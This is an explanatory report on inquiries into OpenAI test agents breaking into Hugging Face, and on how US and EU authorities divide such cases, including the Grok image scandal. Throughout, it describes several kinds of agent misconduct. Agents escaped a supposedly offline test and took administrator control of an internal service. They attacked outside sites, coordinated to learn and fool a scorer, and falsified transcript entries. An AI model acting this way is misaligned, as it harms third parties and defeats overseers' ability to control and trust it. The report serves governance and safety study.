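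## Who is investigating the OpenAI breach of Hugging Face, and what evidence do they have?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts developers' AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that can act on its own, for instance by running commands or browsing the web. A Senate subcommittee, the FTC and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries, mostly under general powers. No US body has the job of publishing an independent account of a failure like this one, whereas the NTSB could publish one after Waymo's cars passed school buses in Austin. OpenAI holds most of the evidence the investigators need. The public record comes largely from OpenAI, Hugging Face and a small team of researchers to whom OpenAI gave access.

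### From the first warnings to the last copy

The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection, and switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available, and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The prototype did most of the damage.

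In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI described warning signs from as early as May. Agents in training runs had begun leaving each other notes in an internal software service, and by 26 May some had reached the public internet without permission. An internal team noticed both at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the internal service crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made some fixes and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

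Agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code in its production systems, took internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know which model was behind it.

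OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff looked further after a new alert about agents attacking the company's internal systems. On 20 July the two companies compared their evidence and found the same stolen credentials in both sets. OpenAI concluded that its own models were probably responsible and said so publicly on 21 July. It reported that it had shut down the prototype's family of models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more saved copy that was still in light use.

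Fortune (2026) reported that, in September, independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective found more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had posted messages or shared data without permission. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports at least a dozen further incidents involving OpenAI.

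The Hugging Face breach is an unusually serious case of a known problem. Anthropic disclosed that its model had breached three outside organisations, and Meta reported unsanctioned actions by its agents during cybersecurity tests, according to KQ2 (2026). In May, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had published a report on 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

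### Which US authorities have opened inquiries

Nguyen and colleagues list seven US inquiries. The legal basis is public for only some of them:

| Body | Legal basis | What it can compel | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate subcommittee on disaster management, chaired by Josh Hawley | Congress's oversight power | Documents and testimony, if it issues a subpoena | Sent 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October |
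| FTC | Probably its power over unfair or deceptive practices | Documents, written answers and testimony | Inquiry public since 30 September |
| Coalition of 15 state attorneys general | Each state's own laws | Nothing as a group | Sent a letter on 4 August telling OpenAI to preserve evidence |
| California attorney general | State consumer, data-security and privacy law, and an agreement with OpenAI | Documents and testimony | Has served a subpoena |
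| Alabama attorney general | State law on deceptive trade practices | Documents and written answers | Issued a subpoena on 24 August |
| Montana attorney general | Probably consumer-protection law | Probably documents and testimony | Has announced an investigation |
| Florida attorney general | Apparently a lawsuit it had already filed | Evidence, through the court | Has asked for a temporary injunction |

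Hawley, a Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September. He asked for answers and a wide range of documents, and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). He also accused the company of giving outside reviewers too little information (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI replied publicly that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Hawley's letter is a request, so the next step would be a subpoena if OpenAI leaves questions unanswered. A Democratic senator, Richard Blumenthal, wrote separately to ask about the agents' use of public websites, according to Deccan Chronicle.

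Alabama's demands are public in full. The Office of the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes 16 requests, which extend well beyond the breach. They cover everyone who took part in the tests, the safety measures in place, how OpenAI found out about the breach, the harm to others and any other case of an OpenAI model breaking into a system. The subpoena also requests the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing. OpenAI must preserve relevant records and give reasons for withholding any document as legally privileged.

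A law on deceptive trade practices is an awkward fit because it mainly covers what companies tell their customers. When announcing the subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) accused OpenAI of a complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards, which is closer to an accusation of negligence than of deception. Alabama may therefore find the law more useful for getting evidence than for punishing the breach. Other states have a similar difficulty. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI says the prototype was only ever an internal research tool. If so, a regulator of products would have a weaker basis for acting.

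The coalition, which KQ2 describes as Republican, sent its letter three weeks before Alabama's subpoena. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the other signatories blamed OpenAI for not confirming that its test environment was isolated, according to the copy Pennsylvania published. The letter put OpenAI on notice, which could matter if records later disappear, but a state that wants the records has to use its own legal powers to get them. A different group, led by states including New York and Colorado, was investigating OpenAI before the breach, as ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* reported. Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman in June, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks.

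California probably has the strongest position. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 in return for a binding agreement. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico, the agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta can therefore ask whether OpenAI kept a specific promise, which is easier to establish than whether an accident amounted to deception. The DMV had similar power over Cruise, because Cruise had also accepted conditions in advance. The agreement binds only OpenAI, so it gives California no such power over Anthropic.

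Of the seven inquiries, only the FTC's appears to cover Anthropic as well, although the European Commission is also examining both companies. None of the seven bodies is a lead authority, and none has to share its evidence with the others or publish a finding on the cause. OpenAI may have to answer overlapping questions several times, and each investigator may end up with different documents.

### The FBI, CISA and CAISI

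The breach would normally be a police matter because it involved breaking into a company's computers. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible, and The Decoder reports that it contacted the FBI. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

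Prosecutors could continue even if the complaint were withdrawn, but they might struggle to build a case. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. OpenAI could still be charged over what it tells investigators, as Cruise was.

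Two other federal bodies have relevant expertise. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps organisations prevent and recover from cyberattacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models, largely by agreement with their developers. CAISI's engineers would be better able than most attorneys general to interpret a model's records, but Nguyen and colleagues list neither agency among the investigators. OpenAI promised in August to share its technical report with "relevant government authorities", but did not name them.

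### What the state reporting laws require

Two states have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Under it, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

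The law does not clearly cover the Hugging Face breach. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, such as one of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
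- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This excludes behaviour that a test was designed to bring out.

Nobody was hurt, and no published estimate of the damage is near a billion dollars, so only the last category could apply. There is a good case that it applies in part, because the agents evaded OpenAI's controls and some altered the records of their own actions. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, and the task did not include deceiving OpenAI. But OpenAI could argue that a break-in without lasting harm does not show a greater risk of catastrophe, or that most of what the agents did was evasion rather than deception.

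If the law did apply, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered the incident. Counting from 20 July, when it linked its models to the Hugging Face breach, the report was due on 4 August. Counting from 5 July, when its staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, it was due on 20 July. SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests, so outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed one. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports but has no power under SB 53 to inspect a developer's systems. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

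New York's RAISE Act, as amended, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It is due to take effect in January 2027, so it did not apply in July. Like NHTSA's crash-reporting order, both laws give early warning but little evidence, though they mostly set a higher threshold of harm than the order does.

### Three accounts of the breach

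Hugging Face investigated the breach itself. Its technical timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, recovered from logs that the agents had left on a code-testing service. The company had analysed an earlier set of more than 17,000 events with an AI model running on its own computers, because commercial AI services refused to process the attack commands. The timeline is the best evidence that does not come from OpenAI. It can show what the agents did, but not what instructions they had received or what OpenAI's staff knew.

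OpenAI's report gives a fuller sequence of events, starting in April. The company used its own staff and outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, whom it retained to assist its lawyers. Companies often arrange such work through lawyers, which can make some of it privileged. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, or any of the agents' messages that its staff had shown at a security conference. The report concentrates on technical lessons, and OpenAI wrote that it was still separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing.

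The third account comes from two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

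OpenAI agreed to seven questions with the team and set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The questions covered which models were involved, what the agents did and why, and whether they concealed it or worked together. Other matters were out of scope, including:

- the extent of the security compromise
- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes
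- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- the warning signs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues stated that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they had marked. They also acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside researchers, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their findings.

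In return, the researchers got evidence that no authority is known to have. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which record everything an agent did along with its written reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied many more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The researchers estimated that the final set covered more than 90% of activity on the message board. They revised and expanded their report after each of the later visits. An investigator who stopped after the first two days would have had a less complete account and might not have known it.

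The team's access also led to a different explanation of why the agents attacked. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. The agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to evade. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is more convincing because they traced it through the agents' messages and reasoning. The disagreement matters for the remedy, because keeping answers off the internet would do little about agents that already had the answers and wanted to hide how they got them.

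### What an investigation of a model needs

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's failure into three categories, and each needs different evidence. System factors are choices in design and development. Contextual factors are the circumstances the agent worked in, such as the tools it could use. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent understood information or made decisions, and these happen closest in time to the harm.

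System factors, context and agent error all contributed to the breach. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be highly persistent, according to Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*. The context included impossible tasks, a shared software service and other agents to consult. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. The agents were also wrong about the scorer. These categories fit the agents' most troubling choice less well. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, so they had not simply misunderstood their instructions.

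METR's list of what investigators need, as reported by The Decoder, is more demanding. Investigators should be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough inquiries, METR would also retrain models without parts of their data to see which parts caused the behaviour.

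The table compares these needs with what outsiders are known to have:

| Evidence | What it could show | Who holds it | What outsiders have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of the intrusion | What the agents did and what they took | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Hugging Face's timeline and OpenAI's summary |
| Agents' transcripts and messages | Why the agents acted, and whether they hid it | OpenAI | METR's team read or analysed most of those from 7 to 13 July |
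| Stored versions of the prototype | Whether the behaviour would happen again | OpenAI | No access |
| Test settings and instructions | What the agents were told, and which safeguards were off | OpenAI | METR's team summarised the instructions |
| Training data | How the behaviour arose | OpenAI | No access |
| Staff messages and records of alerts | Who knew what, and who decided to continue | OpenAI | OpenAI's summary. Hawley and Alabama have asked for more |

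After the breach, OpenAI moved the prototype to encrypted storage and told METR's team that even OpenAI's own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked two companies' systems, but it means nobody can rerun the test to see whether a different instruction or a stricter safeguard would have prevented the attack. An outside body would need both the right to obtain the model and a secure place to run it.

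The agents may also have affected the evidence. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case the researchers found was a small experiment and easy to spot. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to the system that stored the message board, and the next day OpenAI made the copy that METR's team used. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

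The researchers also had to rely on AI to read the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes they were slow to catch, and in one case played down an agent's deception. They could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. A state attorney general's office would face the same volume of material with fewer specialists. Alabama's instructions for producing records, which call for numbered page images and searchable text, are better suited to emails than to transcripts of that length.

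The state letter telling OpenAI to preserve evidence arrived 15 days after the company identified its models as the likely cause. By then OpenAI had removed accounts the agents had created, wiped compromised machines and begun rebuilding its systems. It had to do much of this to stop the attack, and it reported preserving some of the material. During those two weeks, OpenAI alone decided what to keep. Cruise was in a similar position on the first night after its crash, when it held the only complete recording.

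### The dismissal of three researchers

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported the two sides' conflicting explanations in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had faulted the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

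The two accounts are partly compatible, since an employee whose job is to work with outside evaluators could still send them something that company policy forbids. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge, and the company holds both. Nguyen and colleagues treat the firings as a reprisal against people who had raised alarms, but the public evidence does not settle whether they were. It is also unclear whether the disputed messages concerned the Hugging Face breach.

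Whatever the reason, the firings could make staff less willing to talk. The three wrote that they feared a chilling effect on open disagreement about safety inside the company. Outside reviewers who rely on voluntary interviews would be affected first, whereas an authority with subpoena power can require an employee to testify. SB 53 protects some employees who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but it does not list outside evaluators like METR. Alabama had already asked OpenAI to identify employees who had raised concerns about model testing, so it may be able to question the three about what they saw.

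### The model's behaviour or the company's decisions?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour help the company's defence. They say words like "rogue" and "misaligned" make the breach look like the act of an independent machine, when it resulted from people's decisions about goals, safeguards and oversight. They would treat it as a conventional failure of safeguards, for which a company can be held responsible. Their evidence is that OpenAI had several chances to stop during the 64 days from the first warning on 26 May to the last shutdown on 29 July.

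The dates broadly support them, though their presentation is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. The company began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, which shortens the delay to 54 days. They also link the figure of 1,200 agents to the 27 June alert, but Wijk and colleagues counted those agents on a message board that began on 8 July. OpenAI's staff were looking at something smaller in June. Even so, by 5 July they knew that agents had taken over an internal service, and the company restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why nobody had told them.

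The two published reports explain how one agent recruited others to the attack, but not who approved the restart on 7 July or what that person knew. Wijk and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's response, and OpenAI left its procedures to a separate review.

But studying behaviour need not excuse the company. The NTSB, for example, studied the Williston driver's behaviour closely, and this led it to fault Autopilot's design. Similarly, the agents' transcripts show them struggling with impossible tasks that OpenAI had given them, on a shared service that OpenAI had provided. An inquiry confined to management might also miss what happened in training, and would then be of little use to Anthropic or Meta, whose agents misbehaved under different managers. Nguyen and colleagues' objection applies more strongly to the limits OpenAI set on METR's work than to studying models at all.

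Their objection also applies less to the legal demands than to the published reports. Hawley asked for internal communications and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions, and Alabama asked how OpenAI discovered the breach and what safety measures it had. The answers could show who decided to restart the tests, but neither Hawley nor Alabama has to publish them.

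## How does Europe decide which authority takes an AI case?

The European Union's AI Act tries to settle in advance which authority supervises an AI system, whereas no US body had the job of leading the inquiries into the Hugging Face breach. The Act assigns a supervisor according to the kind of product involved and who made the underlying model. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls this a hybrid model because member states and the European Commission share the work. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the Commission a larger share.

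### Who supervises what

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Under *Article 88*, reproduced by activeMind.legal, national authorities can ask the Commission to use this power.

For finished products, which the Act calls AI systems, the default supervisor is a national market surveillance authority, a body that checks whether products on sale comply with EU law. These authorities will enforce the rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The amendment postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

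The AI Office takes over from the national authorities in two situations, set out in European Commission's *Article 75*:

| What is under investigation | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| A system built on its own provider's model, as ChatGPT is | The AI Office |
| A system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office |
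| Most other systems | National market surveillance authorities |
| A system that an EU institution uses | The European Data Protection Supervisor |

The second row has exceptions. National authorities keep authority over AI systems related to products already covered by EU product-safety law, and over those used in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They also keep authority over certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. Most of these fields already have a specialist regulator.

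If the taxi passenger from the opening example had broken her leg in a European city, a national authority would supervise the voice assistant and the AI Office would supervise the model behind it, because different companies made them. If the model's developer had itself sold the assistant, the AI Office would probably supervise both.

A national authority that is investigating a high-risk AI system and cannot get information about the model can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. California's regulators have no similar way to get a developer's records. A taxi's voice assistant may not count as high-risk, in which case the authority could not use this procedure.

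A national authority can also ask the AI Office to look into a system that the Office supervises. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, and a developer may delete its chat logs well before then.

### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly and require the company to reduce a risk. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Cornelißen considered it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

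The AI Office also has inspection powers over the AI systems it supervises. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can order a company to explain its system and to retain any data they may need. If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help the officials, with the police if necessary.

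These inspection powers cover systems such as ChatGPT, but it is unclear how much they help when the failure involves a model under test. OpenAI's main offices are also in San Francisco, where the EU cannot carry out inspections. In the Hugging Face case, the AI Office may have to rely on document requests and its own evaluation of the models. An order to keep data would have been especially useful in July, while OpenAI was cleaning up.

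Article 75a also limits the AI Office to using what it collects under that article for the purposes of the AI Act. If a privacy regulator or a prosecutor were interested in the same event, the office could not simply hand them a transcript.

The unit with these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office as significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a policy organisation, for at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, including Hjalmar Wijk, who studied the agents' transcripts at OpenAI for METR. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission.

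### Two routes for reporting incidents

The Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems and for the most advanced general-purpose models, those that it classes as posing systemic risk:

| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most advanced models (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The national authority where the incident happened, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | The AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities |
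| Deadline | Generally 15 days, 10 for a death and 2 for the most disruptive incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| In practice | Waits for the postponed high-risk rules | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 |

The route for high-risk systems protects the evidence better because a company must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Article 55 has no equivalent rule. A voluntary code of practice that most of the leading developers have signed fills in some of the detail, including a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, so a company has less legal reason to delay.

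Deciding which incidents count is harder. The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta (2026) say in *AI Goes Off Script* that the Hugging Face breach arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidance does include cybersecurity breaches, but they point out that it isn't binding. Herbosch, who sits on the Scientific Panel, and Hannes Bastians conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

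OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. California officials said it fell below the threshold of the state's reporting law, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a research organisation. GovAI also notes that EU law does not require an independent investigation of a reported incident, or require the company to share what it learned with other developers. The AI Office can investigate a reported incident but does not have to.

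### The German website

In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents had permission only to read the site, but they got around the restriction and posted about 18,000 messages, swapping answers to test questions and tips for escaping the controls on them. The public learned of it when researchers published their findings on 4 September.

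Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI had reported the incident. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reports that Regnier told reporters on 7 September that the Commission had "indeed received an incident report" and was looking into the matter. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) gives the same account and names OpenAI as the sender. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not notified the AI Office of the German incident. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, or OpenAI may have sent something that the Commission did not regard as a formal notification.

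Euractiv's article was mainly about another case, from May, in which independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report. OpenAI described the agents' work on RubyGems as harmless and said it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI reads "serious incident" narrowly, which fits what the company is known to have reported.

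The Commission was therefore the obvious authority for both incidents, but it may have learned of them from the researchers. Naming in advance the authority that receives reports still has some value. Australia had no such arrangement, and according to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the government's Medicare statistics portal, and did so by writing to a general public inbox.

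### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models in the autumn. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the recipients. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had both broken into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

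On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations. The answer will affect how strongly Europeans feel about the case, but it shouldn't decide jurisdiction, which depends mainly on whether the company puts its models on the EU market.

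European officials have not had to argue about who should take the case. One office is examining two companies with the same questions and can compare their answers. But the Commission is running an enforcement investigation, so it has no duty to publish an account of what caused the breaches and may settle without publishing one.

### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Both companies' agents got out during tests, so lawyers have argued since October that the Act does not cover these incidents.

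Their case is strongest for the research prototype, which OpenAI says it never meant to release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes purely experimental ones. A practical argument is that companies might run fewer tests like ExploitGym, which measures how dangerous a model is, if they risked a fine whenever one went wrong.

The Commission has several possible answers:

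- **Duties that begin before release.** Providers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. That duty would make little sense if the Act ignored everything before the launch. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.
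- **The released model.** GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. If it was on the EU market by then, OpenAI owed the full set of duties for it, and the exemption covers only activity before a model's release.
- **Internal use.** Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has set out a case that the Act applies once a company puts a system to work internally, even if no customer can use it. This would matter if agents escaped while doing ordinary work for OpenAI's staff. It helps less with a test, which is what the exemption names.
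- **Real-world testing.** The exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions. But the Act defines these as deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose, so an accidental escape fits poorly.

The second answer is probably the safest for the Commission, which could accept that the test was exempt and still ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed and secured a model it was selling. Virkkunen's three topics suit that approach, since a company has to deal with all of them for a model on the market. The weakness is that the fine would then concern the company's precautions around Sol, and the prototype might remain outside the law.

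A company could also challenge a fine because the breach of Hugging Face took place in July, about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Commission can still reasonably ask what happened, because the duties had applied to new models since August 2025.

GovAI wants legislators to extend reporting explicitly to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and to near misses. That would remove much of the argument over whether a company has to report. The AI Office's power to punish the company for the escape would still depend on the exemption.

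### Grok's sexualised images

The agent incidents raise one question under the Act, whether one company kept control of its model. A scandal in early 2026 involved more areas of law. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

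Five European and British authorities had files open by the end of February:

| Authority | Law | What it is examining | Step taken in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Online Safety Act | Whether X protected people in the UK from illegal content | Opened an investigation on 12 January |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Opened proceedings on 26 January |
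| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK privacy regulator | Data protection law | How X and xAI used people's personal data | Opened investigations on 3 February |
| Paris prosecutors | Criminal law | Among other things, complicity in spreading sexual images of children | Searched X's French offices on 3 February, in an inquiry begun in 2025 |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Whether X's European company had a lawful basis and adequate safeguards | Opened an inquiry on 17 February |

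Each of the five authorities had a legitimate reason to act, and their work overlapped mostly in the facts they needed. All of them had to know what Grok would produce, which safeguards X had switched on and when managers learned of the problem. To protect that evidence, the Commission ordered X on 8 January, before opening proceedings, to keep all documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The US states' letter to OpenAI did not have the legal force of such an order.

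Britain had a gap because Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate app and website, as it announced in February. The Online Safety Act covers services where users encounter one another's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time, without searching the web, may not fit any of these categories. Ofcom could therefore investigate X over an image that Grok posted there, but not xAI over the same image made in the standalone app. It left open the possibility of examining whether xAI had obeyed the age-check rules for pornography. The ICO's case did cover xAI, because data protection law depends on the use of personal data and not on the type of service, but it addresses only part of the harm. Later in February, the UK government promised to bring all chatbots under the illegal-content rules.

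Before any regulator had reached a decision, X restricted image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January and said within a week that it had stopped Grok on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. None of the five authorities had published a finding by the end of February.

EU legislators also amended the AI Act, which had no specific ban on such tools when the scandal broke. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The AI Office would enforce the ban against Grok on two grounds, because xAI makes both the model and the chatbot, and because X is a very large platform. The first ground also covers the standalone app. The EU has therefore closed,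 at least on paper, the gap that stopped Ofcom.

But the new ban adds a sixth possible case over the same conduct. The AI Act does not specify which of the Commission's own teams should investigate first, or whether a privacy regulator or prosecutor should wait.

### The lead-authority rule in data protection

EU data protection law has more developed rules for overlap, at least among regulators of the same kind. Every member state has its own data protection authority, and a company like X affects people in all of them. Under Article 56 of the GDPR, the authority in the country of the company's main EU establishment leads on its cross-border activities. X's European company is in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads on Grok. The AI Act instead selects an authority by the type of product and its maker.

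The lead authority investigates but cannot decide the case alone:

1. It shares relevant information with the other authorities concerned, and sends them a draft decision.
2. They have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection.
3. If the lead authority rejects the objection, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit.
4. The board settles the dispute by a binding vote, and the lead authority issues a final decision that follows it.

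Objections from other authorities can greatly change the outcome of a case. In a case about WhatsApp's transparency, the Irish authority proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million. Other authorities objected, the European Data Protection Board sided with them on several points, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. An authority that considers a case urgent can also act in its own country for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority.

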